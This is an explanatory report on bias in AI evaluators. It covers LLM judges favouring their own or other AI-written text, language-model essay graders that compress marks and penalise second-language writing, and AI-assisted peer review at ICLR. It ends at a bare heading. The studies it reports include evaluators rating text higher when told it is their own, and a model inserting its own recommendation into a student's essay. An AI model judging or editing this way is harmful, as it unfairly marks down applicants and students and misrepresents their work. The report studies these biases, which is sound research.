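The two best-known explanations for any self-preference that remains after these controls date from 2024. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that an evaluator recognizes its own text and rates it higher. They studied news summaries and found that the better a model was at picking out its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

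Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity instead. Their measure was perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word, and for a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. It is 4 if the model gives every word a probability of one in four, and 20 if it gives every word one in twenty. (In practice models work with fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.) Wataoka and colleagues found that evaluators gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever had written it. A model's own writing is predictable to that model, so the model would favor it even without recognizing it as its own.

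If familiarity alone causes self-preference, an evaluator should treat its own text and another model's text alike when both are equally predictable. If recognition is the cause, self-preference should be strong when the evaluator can identify its own text and disappear when it can't. Pombal and colleagues tested both predictions with nine open models. The table gives the same ratio as before, where one means equal treatment.

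| Task | Own text, recognised | Own text, not recognised | Own and other text, both with low perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.88 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Medical advice | 1.01 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Following instructions | 1.16 | 1.09 | 0.94 |

The code results support recognition more than familiarity as the cause of the preference. Evaluators were lenient towards programs they identified as their own and rather strict with those they did not. After matching on perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 (margin of error 1.10 to 2.61). The other two rows provide little evidence about familiarity, because these nine models barely favoured themselves on those tasks to begin with.

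The self-recognition explanation also has problems. The researchers tested for it by asking each evaluator whether it had written a given text, but a model might answer yes because it judges the program to be correct. That favorable judgment would then produce both the claim of authorship and the lenient verdict. Żatuchin also cites two studies that looked for self-recognition across ten models and found no consistent ability. Panickssery and colleagues' correlation is now harder to interpret too, because when Roytburg and colleagues reran the news-summary experiment with the control, the self-preference of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 turned negative.

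Length was another possible cause. On code, the ratio was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of an evaluator's programs and 5.3 for the longest quarter. Longer programs are harder to check, so task difficulty may again explain the increase. On medical advice, the ratio rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on simple instructions there was no trend.

Style also seems to matter. *Beyond the Surface* (Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference against verdicts from independent models. According to Żatuchin's summary, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Either explanation could account for this, since changing the style makes a text both less recognisable and less familiar.

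### What happens when the evaluator is told who wrote it

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from their experiment by having models select sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters. They asked each model 30 times to choose the 20 that would make the best story. The selections were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection correctly about half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance.

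The same ten models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score than they gave the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other evaluator also rated Kimi's selections highly. Across all ten evaluators the gap averaged 0.18 points, and it stayed at 0.18 when the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each evaluator. But two evaluators barely distinguished between selections, and without them the adjusted gap was 0.003.

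That is good evidence against a general tendency toward self-preference, but individual models may still show it. When the researchers kept all ten evaluators and let self-preference vary by model, the average was again indistinguishable from zero, but the models differed widely.

In the second experiment, the researchers paired selections that an evaluator had scored almost equally when it didn't know the source. They then showed the evaluator these selections again, described as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half the descriptions were false. Selections labelled as the evaluator's own scored 0.43 points higher, whether or not the label was true. All ten models showed the effect. For six of them, the "own" label raised scores above the unlabelled rating and the "other" label lowered them.

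Chae and colleagues repeated this with 90 research proposals, after a separate model had rewritten them in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten. It also raised the scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered the score for feasibility, so the label does not just make the evaluator more lenient overall.

The researchers argue that their blind experiment counts against familiarity as a cause of the bias, because a model's own choices should be the most familiar to it. This seems too strong, because Wataoka and colleagues measured how predictable the wording was, and here the wording came from a fixed list. The experiment shows that models do not, on average, favour their own choices of content when they didn't write the prose, but it doesn't test whether they favour their own prose. The result is also consistent with recognition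 as a cause, if the evaluators couldn't identify their own selections without seeing their own writing.

Résumés and essays don't normally come with a note telling the AI evaluator that it wrote them. But a chatbot may have similar information when an applicant has it draft a cover letter and then asks for a score in the same conversation, because the earlier messages show that it wrote the letter. The chatbot may then score the letter higher than an employer's copy of the same model would.

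Labels can also lower the ratings AI writing receives. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which evaluators rated text highest when it was labeled as an expert's, lower when it was labeled as an ordinary person's, and lower still when it was labeled as a language model's. An evaluator might therefore prefer AI prose when nobody mentions its source but mark it down when the applicant discloses that AI wrote it.

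### A taste that models share

Nearly all of these experiments compare one model's text with another's, but for job applicants and students, the more important comparison is often between a model's text and a person's. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *AI–AI bias*, using 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. Each item had a description by a person and one by each of five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's, with each pair presented in both orders.

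The AI evaluators chose the AI-written description about 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films. GPT-4's product descriptions did best, winning 77% to 95% of comparisons depending on the evaluator, but people chose them over the human-written ones only 36% of the time. The evaluators chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions 55% to 76% of the time, while people chose them 29% of the time.

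The prompts asked which product to recommend, not which description was better written. Both texts described the same product, so a model that chose based on the prose was treating good writing as evidence of a good product. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, explains how the researchers kept the facts equal. GPT-4 reduced each human advertisement to a plain list of features, and the models wrote new advertisements from that list. The AI-written advertisements were therefore not based on any extra information, unlike the AI-written résumé summaries. Better salesmanship did not fully explain the preference either. With a second prompt that did not ask for an attractive description, GPT-4 as evaluator chose GPT-4's text 87% of the time, compared with 88% for the original prompt.

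The evidence for research papers is weaker. The models wrote their abstracts from the full text, so they could have included more or better information than the human abstracts did. In the first version, GPT-4 chose its own abstracts over human ones 77% of the time, and human judges chose them 60% of the time. Laurito and colleagues concluded that they could not tell bias from better writing there. The human judges in that version were research assistants, not shoppers or reviewers, and the researchers called the comparison preliminary.

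Position affected the percentages too. In one set of comparisons, Llama 3.1 70B chose the first product description 92% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders keeps position from favouring either text overall, but it also pulls the result towards 50%. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of who wrote it, and otherwise picks the AI-written text 90% of the time. It would choose the AI-written text in only 58% of comparisons (half of the 80%, which is 40%, plus 90% of the remaining 20%, which is 18%). Some of the evaluators may therefore have preferred AI writing more strongly than their percentages suggest.

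The same five models wrote and judged, so Żatuchin could also test whether each one favoured its own text. For products, evaluators chose their own model's text over the human one 78.8% of the time, and another model's text 77.5% of the time. Over all three datasets, the gap was 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.8 to 4.6. A gap of five points would almost certainly have shown up. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and notes that the question bears on its business, but he calculated his figures from the original researchers' public data.

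This agrees with the résumé experiment, in which GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred its own summaries to applicants' but chose DeepSeek-V3's over its own. Recognition cannot explain either result, because an evaluator that rewarded its own text should have liked other models' text less. Familiarity is a better explanation, since models learn from much of the same material and one model's prose is probably quite predictable to another. A third possibility is that developers train models to give the kind of answer raters reward, and the models then apply the same standard as evaluators. Separating familiarity from this effect of training would require human and AI texts that are equally predictable to the evaluator. If it still preferred the AI texts, familiarity could not be the whole reason.

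### From checkable answers to essays and résumés

Chen and colleagues argue that their results should extend to more subjective tasks. They reason that a model's habits as an evaluator come from its training and do not depend on whether the task has a right answer. Subjective work also contains parts that an evaluator can check, such as the factual claims and logic in a persuasive essay.

The second point applies better to essays than to résumés. If a student gives the wrong date for a treaty, a capable evaluator can mark the error however well the sentence reads. In a maths problem, the correct answer can override a preference for one style of writing. A résumé summary contains little that can be checked. The evaluator usually can't find out whether an applicant really led a team of twelve, and when two versions of a summary make the same claims, it can choose between them only by their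 wording.

The controls are also harder to apply. Roytburg and colleagues needed to know which answers were inferior, and for open-ended requests they relied on a majority vote of three other models. This guards against self-preference, because those models were not judging their own work. But if all language models favor AI writing, the panel will count the AI-written text as better. Pombal and colleagues had the same problem with medical advice, where the reference was a vote among five models. For résumés and essays, people would have to provide the reference judgments.

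Evaluators are not consistently more biased when the task is more subjective. The control by Roytburg and colleagues removed on average 99% of measured self-preference on maths and 79% on open-ended requests, which suggests that more of it remains in subjective work. For news summaries, however, the control removed more than 100%. In Pombal and colleagues' study, GPT-5's ratio was about 20 on code and only 1.5 on medical advice.

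The 89.6% is the share of a model's apparent preference for its own wrong answers that would also benefit another model's wrong answers. It therefore can't be used to discount the résumé results, because an applicant who writes without AI is being compared with AI-written text. In the experiments that included human writing, most of the preference was for AI text in general.

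## How AI graders score student essays and AI-written essays

Research on automated essay scoring began in the 1960s, and public collections now contain thousands of student essays marked by trained people. Researchers can use these to compare an AI grader's marks with human marks. Schools and universities already use human marks as their standard, although these marks are not a ground truth.

### From an essay to a mark

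Older scoring engines measure features of the text. The testing organisation ETS uses one called e-rater alongside human raters for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. It counts errors in grammar, punctuation and word use, and measures things like the number and length of the essay's parts and its average word length. ETS trained it on essays by people, so it gives higher scores to essays with the features that good human essays tend to have.

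A language model can mark an essay without special training. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the essay question, the rubric, the range of marks and the essay, and asked for a mark with a short explanation. Other researchers have the model mark each criterion separately and then combine the marks into an overall mark using fixed weights. A developer can also fine-tune the model by training it further on essays that people have marked.

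### Measuring agreement with human graders

The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa. It compares how far apart two graders' marks are with how far apart they would be by chance:

kappa = 1 − D / C

D is the average squared difference between the two graders' marks for each essay. C is the average squared difference after pairing every mark from one grader with every mark from the other, regardless of which essays they belong to. Identical marks give a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Squaring makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

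Here is an invented example with five essays and two AI graders.

| Essay | Human grader | AI grader A | AI grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 4 |

For grader A, D is 1 and C is 5, so kappa is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. For grader B, D is 0.8 and C is 4, which also gives 0.80. But grader A marks every essay too low, while grader B makes small mistakes in both directions and is right on average. If the pass mark is 4, grader A fails the third essay, but grader B passes every essay that the human passed. Correlation, another common measure, doesn't detect this problem because constant differences don't affect it, so grader A's marks have a perfect correlation of 1 with the human's.

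Real AI graders differ in severity by much more than this. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four providers mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below it, although all the models had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed with their human marks but failed with the marks from Amazon's Nova Lite.

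Severity also changed when a provider updated its model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that upgraded between terms would think its students had got worse. Averaging several marks from the same model gives a steadier score but does not remove the bias.

The human marks for the Brazilian essays came from practice websites, so they are a weak standard for judging which models are too harsh. The American school essays that Sunkavalli also used are a better standard because two trained raters marked each one. Those raters' average marks differed by about 1% of the scale. All 11 models tested on these essays were harsher than the raters, with average marks 12% to 31% of the scale lower.

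### What AI graders reward

Mathew and colleagues tested language models as graders on two sets of American school essays and one set by undergraduates learning English. On the school essays, the two human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.72, while no model got above 0.30 with either of them. The best model result on the undergraduate essays was 0.34. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones. On one set of school essays, Llama 3's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with a human rater's but a kappa of only 0.30, a gap that a systematic scoring error would produce.

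The researchers then read the essays on which the models and human raters disagreed most. Human raters gave very low marks to short, underdeveloped essays, but the models often gave them higher marks, with comments that the essays had at least addressed the question. At the top of the scale, the models took marks off for spelling and punctuation mistakes that human raters overlooked in essays with well-developed arguments.

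These were general-purpose models with no training in essay marking. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) cites kappas of 0.75 to 0.86 for the best purpose-built systems, at least as high as for the two human raters in the Alberta study. However, a teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot is not using one of those systems.

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) found an even stronger tendency to give middling marks. They had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a British university. Depending on the version and the prompt, the average AI mark was between 3.6 points below and 7.3 points above the human average of 66.1, but marks for individual essays ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above it. The researchers'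 statistical model predicted that ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that a person had marked at 50, and about 67 to one that a person had marked at 80. Giving ChatGPT examples of human marks and feedback helped only a little.

Some of this pattern would appear with any second grader. An essay with a very high mark often had a generous marker as well as a good argument, so another person would probably mark it lower. The effect is stronger here because Kay and colleagues chose essays to cover a wide range of marks, and only one person had marked each essay. But it could only explain such a flat result by itself if the human marks had almost nothing to do with quality.

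Sunkavalli tested for the same problem by using one human rater's marks to sort essays by quality and a second rater's marks to judge the AI graders. In two of the four sets of school essays, the models still gave weak essays higher marks and strong essays lower marks than the second rater did. The pattern disappeared in the third set and reversed in the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. The pattern is therefore common, but a school can't assume its own AI grader will show it.

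Newer models also give marks closer to the middle of the scale than people do. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led study, combined the marks of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for psychology essays from three British universities. The combined mark fell in the same degree class as the human one 63% of the time at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. It was several points lower than the human mark for essays that people had marked at 75, and several points higher for essays they had marked at 50.

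The AI marks in that study rose slightly with an essay's length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and use of connecting words. The human marks hardly depended on any of these. The result for length seems to contradict the Alberta study, in which the models gave short essays marks that were too high. The results may differ because some school essays are too short to contain a developed argument, which human raters penalise heavily, whereas most university essays are long enough that a few hundred extra words don't raise the human mark.

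### Second-language writers

A grader that deducts too much for small language errors will be hardest on people writing in a second language. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for this bias by changing the style of an answer while trying to keep its content the same. They wrote answers to 20 essay questions in standard English, then made three more versions of each: one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They told Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

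The models penalised all three anyway. Non-native phrasing lowered scores by 1.35 points out of ten with Llama and 0.90 with Qwen, and informal language lowered them by 1.90 and 1.20. Grammar errors had a smaller effect, at 0.60 and 0.30 points. The same changes made little difference to scores in mathematics and programming, where the models could check whether the answer was right.

Jadhav and colleagues did not have people mark the altered essays under the same instructions, and teachers might also find it hard to ignore style. But *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compared models with human raters on three collections that included essays by learners of English. The models were often harsher than people on grammar and conventions such as spelling.

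When ETS had GPT-4o mark student essays on a scale of one to six, the model marked Asian American students 1.1 points lower than human raters did, compared with 0.9 points lower for white, Black and Hispanic students. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, suggests that because GPT-4o rarely gave a 6, it may have marked down many Asian American students who had received 6s from people. If so, the difference between groups came from the same compression of marks that Kay and colleagues found. Language may not explain the difference, since many Asian Americans are native speakers of English.

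Second-language writers can avoid these penalties by asking a model to rewrite their essays in standard English, so they have a stronger reason than most students to use one, even when their arguments need no help.

### Whether AI-written essays get higher marks

An AI grader might give AI-written essays higher marks than people do only because it marks all essays higher. To rule this out, a study needs to have both the AI grader and human graders mark essays by students and by models. Very few studies have done this, and the best evidence comes from a grading engine that is not a language model.

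That study, *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024), used essays from ten models, each of which wrote 200 essays across two GRE questions. Professional GRE raters and e-rater scored all 2,000 essays from 0 to 6. The human raters didn't know that any were AI-generated. The table shows average scores for five of the models.

| Writer | Human raters | e-rater | Difference |
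|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

e-rater gave higher average scores than people to all ten models. The most extreme case is Llama 1, an early model whose essays the human raters thought were very poor. e-rater gave them about a 4, the score for a competent analysis. General generosity is an unlikely explanation, because earlier research had found that e-rater agrees well with people on human-written essays. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the AI-generated essays had nearly perfect language but shallow content, and that e-rater's features could measure only the language.

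A language model also reads the argument, so it may not make the same mistake. Even among older scoring systems, the direction of the error depended on the design. *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (2023) tested several systems trained on human essays. The traditional ones, including those that rely on measured features, scored human text considerably higher than GPT-written text.

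There is much less evidence on language models as graders. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models rated GPT-generated essays above human-written ones. Fenollosa, who grades student reports, compared his own marks with a model's and wrote on his blog that the model gave very high marks to badly reasoned reports that AI had written. He judged both quality and authorship himself, and he may have marked a report down because he thought AI had written it.

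Model graders have overmarked AI-generated work in mathematics. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), three models marked AI-generated proofs for problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad and gave scores up to 22 times as high as those from human graders. The models often gave points for wrong or missing reasoning. The study had no student proofs for comparison, so the models may overmark bad proofs by people just as much.

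Human markers also often rate AI essays above student essays, so an AI grader that does this is not necessarily making a mistake. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the marks that three students of Korean language and literature gave to six essays by school students and 24 by AI models. On a 100-point rubric, the AI essays averaged 71.79 and the school students' essays 53.44. Spelling and suitably formal language accounted for 45% of the gap. The school students did better on original content and natural Korean phrasing, although the markers agreed poorly on both. The sample was very small, and the markers had helped to design the rubric after seeing which earlier essays were AI-generated. Even so, a rubric that gives many points for correct, formal prose will favour AI essays whether a person or a model applies it.

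AI-written essays will therefore probably score well with AI graders. Few studies have tested whether AI graders score them higher than human graders do, or by how much.

### When the model changes the argument

Most students who use AI do not submit essays written entirely by AI, so graders will more often see a student's draft that a model has revised. In their experiments, Abdulhai and colleagues found that even a grammar edit could reverse a student's conclusion. They also compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

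The 86 students had each written a draft about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. The researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments to revise from. They used software that represents each essay as a point, with similar texts close together, and measured how far each revision had moved from the draft. The students' revisions moved short distances in different directions, while the models' revisions moved much further, all in a similar direction, into an area with no human essays.

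This measure responds to wording as well as meaning, so the distances don't show how much of the argument changed. The printed examples are better evidence of changes to the argument. One student wrote that both sides had valid points but that the benefits of self-driving cars outweighed the drawbacks. In a general edit, GPT-5-mini added that continued investment was "the responsible course", a recommendation that was not in the student's paragraph.

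Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 adults to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. But the participants chose how much to use it, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

Rubrics often include marks for a clear position and good supporting reasons, but a reader can't tell from the essay or the mark whether the student or the model came up with them.

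### What a mark measures once polish is free

ETS could use grammar and organisation to predict a good essay because students who write well usually reason well too. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, explains that this link no longer holds when a model writes the prose. Correct grammar is part of what a language test is meant to measure, but it is only indirect evidence in an essay meant to test reasoning, and a student can now produce it without reasoning well. Employers have a similar problem with well-written cover letters.

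If a rubric gives ten marks each for prose and reasoning, a student who scores 5 for prose and 9 for reasoning gets the same total, 14, as one with those scores reversed. If both have a model polish their essays to a 9 for prose, the stronger thinker gets 18 and the other still gets 14. AI polishing could therefore make the total a better guide to reasoning if everyone uses it and the grader marks reasoning separately. But if only the weaker thinker uses AI, the better prose can hide the difference in reasoning. A grader that treats fluent prose as a sign of good reasoning will also give both students too many marks for reasoning.

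Examiners can still keep AI tools out of supervised exams, so the prose there is the student's own, but coursework is harder to control. Hao recommends that scoring systems give more weight to evidence, depth of analysis and strength of argument, though these are harder to score automatically than grammar.

Rules on AI marking differ between exam bodies. In England, the exams regulator Ofqual does not allow AI to be the only marker for the qualifications it regulates, which include GCSEs and A levels. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson says the regulator supports research into using AI to check human marking. She also warns that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that an AI grader is measuring the right thing.

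Automated systems already produce official marks. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) cites PTE Academic, an English-language test with fully automated scoring. Texas used both automated and human scoring for its state school tests in spring 2024. According to the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR hybrid scoring study*, answers went to human scorers when the scoring engine's confidence in its score was low. This helps with answers that are difficult for the engine to score, but the engine's confidence may still be high for a polished essay with a weak argument.

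## Do AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers?

Some conferences publish their papers, reviews and decisions, so researchers can look for a preference for AI writing in real judgements as well as in experiments. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Reviewers who used AI appeared especially favourable to AI-assisted papers, but most of this difference disappeared when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper. Leniency towards weak papers, whether AI-assisted or not, may explain much of the rest.

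### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

The researchers couldn't see who had used a model, so they estimated it from vocabulary. Their method relies on two lists of word frequencies, one from computer science abstracts by people and one from a model's paraphrases of those abstracts. Suppose a word appears once per 1,000 words in the human abstracts and five times per 1,000 in the paraphrases. If a new text uses it twice per 1,000 words, the text looks like a mixture in which a share α (alpha) comes from a model:

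(1 − α) × 1 + α × 5 = 2, so α = 0.25

A single word is weak evidence, so the method uses the whole vocabulary and finds the α that makes the text's sentences most probable. Sharma and colleagues classified a paper or review as AI-assisted if α was above 0.15. By that standard, 3.3% of papers and 26.7% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted.

The word lists reflect GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the method may miss text by Claude or Gemini. The lists also come from abstracts, but the researchers applied them to full papers and reviews. Some of the "human-written" papers therefore probably contain AI text. Mislabelling papers this way usually makes two groups look more alike than they are, which could hide some real favouritism.

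### An apparent kindness of 0.38 points

The main analysis uses 74,414 pairs from ICLR 2024 and 2025, because ICLR also publishes the papers it rejects. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews were more generous to both kinds of paper, but AI-assisted papers gained 0.38 points more. Sharma and colleagues checked this with a regression that allows for differences between research areas:

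rating = β₀ + β₁ × paper + β₂ × review + β₃ × paper × review + research area

"Paper" is 1 if the paper is AI-assisted and 0 if it isn't, and "review" works the same way. β₁ is the difference in score between AI-assisted and human-written papers when people review them unaided. β₂ is the extra score that a human-written paper gets from an AI-assisted review. The product of the two variables is 1 only when both the paper and the review are AI-assisted, so β₃, the interaction term, measures any extra score in that case beyond β₁ and β₂. The estimate of β₃ was 0.38, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.53. Research area therefore explained almost none of the apparent favouritism.

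The regression still compares different papers with each other, and it has no measure of how good each one is.

### Comparing reviews of the same paper

Most papers receive three or four reviews, and 10,945 of the ICLR papers had at least one AI-assisted review and one human review. For each of these papers, the researchers subtracted the average human rating from the average AI-assisted rating. AI-assisted reviews were 0.34 points higher for the 405 AI-assisted papers and 0.24 points higher for the 10,540 human-written ones. The extra advantage for AI-assisted papers was therefore 0.10 points, down from 0.38.

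The p-value was 0.058, meaning that a result at least this strong would appear about 6% of the time if AI-assisted reviews treated both kinds of paper alike. The test was one-tailed, so it looked for a difference in only one direction. Testing both directions would give a p-value of about 0.12.

Nearly all the shrinkage came from the AI-assisted papers, whose gain fell from 0.63 to 0.34, while the gain for human-written papers hardly changed. An invented example shows how this can happen. One AI-assisted paper deserves a 5 and gets a 5 from both an AI-assisted review and a human one. Another deserves a 3 and gets a 3 from two human reviews. The AI-assisted reviews average 5 and the human ones 3.67, so AI-assisted reviewers look much kinder even though the reviewers of each paper agreed. Comparing the two reviews of the first paper correctly gives a difference of zero.

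So the AI-assisted papers that received AI-assisted reviews were probably better than those that didn't. Sharma and colleagues don't say why. Perhaps reviewers can dismiss a hopeless paper in a few sentences, so they don't need a model's help.

### Leniency towards weak papers

Comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't remove every difference between AI-assisted papers and other papers. If AI-assisted reviews are lenient mainly to weak papers, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak, then AI-assisted papers will gain more from these reviews on average, even if no reviewer favours them for being AI-assisted.

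Sharma and colleagues measured quality by setting aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper and using its rating to sort the papers into bands. They then compared the remaining reviews. For papers rated 3 or lower, ratings in AI-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in human ones, and the gap shrank to almost nothing as quality rose. The bottom band contained 52% of the AI-assisted papers but only 28% of the human-written ones.

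The next example uses round numbers close to these, with 100 papers of each kind. Weak papers score 3 in human reviews and 3.4 in AI-assisted reviews, and strong papers score 6 in both, regardless of who wrote the paper.

| | Human-written papers | AI-assisted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak papers | 25 | 50 |
| Strong papers | 75 | 50 |
| Average human rating | 5.25 | 4.50 |
| Average AI-assisted rating | 5.35 | 4.70 |
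| Gain from an AI-assisted review | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The AI-assisted papers gain 0.10 points more, even though both kinds of paper get the same treatment at each level of quality. Sharma and colleagues found roughly the same gap within papers. The match is partly coincidence, because real AI-assisted reviews were also somewhat generous to better papers. After accounting for that generosity, the difference in quality might explain most of the 0.10-point gap, but not all of it.

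If leniency is the whole explanation, AI-assisted reviewers should not favour AI-assisted papers over others of similar quality. The table gives the within-paper results for each band.

| Rating in the set-aside review | AI-assisted papers | Human-written papers | Extra kindness to AI-assisted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 173 | 2,595 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 66 | 2,723 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 65 | 2,831 | −0.09 |
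| 8 or higher | 29 | 1,287 | 0.37 |

None of the four differences is statistically significant, and the only large one rests on 29 papers.

Other evidence points to general leniency. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compared reviews of the same papers at ICLR 2024 and found that when an AI-assisted and a human review gave different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time. An AI-assisted review raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points on average. Sharma and colleagues found AI-assisted reviews agreed with the final decision slightly less often than human ones did (73.8% against 77.7%). Among papers that the set-aside reviewer scored 5, nine in ten of the AI-assisted reviews that disagreed with the final decision had recommended accepting a paper that the conference rejected.

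### How much favouritism could remain

These results make a preference of 0.38 points unlikely, but the study could easily miss one of 0.1 or 0.2 points because each band has so few AI-assisted papers.

One human review is also a poor measure of quality. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that two reviewers' final ratings of the same ICLR paper correlated at only 0.33 in 2024 and 2025, so the bottom band must contain some decent papers with one harsh reviewer. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues' original regression, run within each band, showed an extra kindness of about 0.5 points for papers rated 5 or 6, where the within-paper comparison found almost none. The within-paper result is more convincing, because papers in the same band can still differ considerably in quality.

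The researchers also repeated the regression on accepted ICLR papers and found no significant favouritism. This is weak evidence against favouritism, because a paper usually needs high scores to be accepted, and leaving out rejected papers removes most of the cases in which a lenient review stands out. The estimated favouritism was 0.13 points, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.39, which includes the original estimate of 0.38.

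The data from NeurIPS and ICML also consist mostly of accepted papers. Sharma and colleagues describe those results as null, but their appendix reports a significant extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers of 0.18 points on a six-point scale for NeurIPS 2025. That estimate also compares scores across different papers. The within-paper estimates were 0.15 for NeurIPS 2025, which was not significant, and 0.27 for NeurIPS 2024, based on 29 AI-assisted papers. All three estimates are positive, which is a reason not to dismiss the possibility of a small preference.

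AI-assisted reviewers may seem kinder to AI-assisted papers because human reviewers are harsher on them. In the bottom band, human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers about a point lower than human-written ones, while in the top band they rated the two alike. The AI-assisted papers in the bottom band may have been worse. But if human reviewers dislike AI-sounding prose in weak papers, a reviewer who doesn't share that dislike will appear to favour AI-assisted papers.

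### Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o

An AI-assisted review still reflects a person's judgement. To see how a model reviews papers on its own, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025, 60 of them AI-assisted. They avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the real reviews.

GPT-4o's ratings were almost all between 6 and 7, whatever the human reviewers thought of the paper, a pattern researchers call score compression. A 6 at ICLR meant marginally above the acceptance threshold, so GPT-4o would have accepted many papers that people rejected.

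GPT-4o rated AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than people did, and human-written papers 1.62 points higher. The difference of 0.625 points is statistically significant and is the largest remaining sign of favouritism in the study. But compression, where a model's scores vary less than people's, could produce it alone. If a model gives every paper 6.5, and people give human-written papers 4.9 and AI-assisted papers 4.3, the model's scores are 1.6 points above the human ones for human-written papers and 2.2 points above them for AI-assisted papers. That gap of 0.6 points comes entirely from the human ratings.

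In the full ICLR data, human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers almost a point lower than human-written ones. If the 540 papers were typical, GPT-4o must also have scored AI-assisted papers slightly lower, though by less than people did. On accepted papers, which people rated about the same whether or not AI had helped to write them, the difference between the two groups disappeared. A model that cannot tell good papers from bad ones would produce these results, but a model that can, and that favours AI-assisted papers, might produce similar ones.

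### Leniency in metareviews

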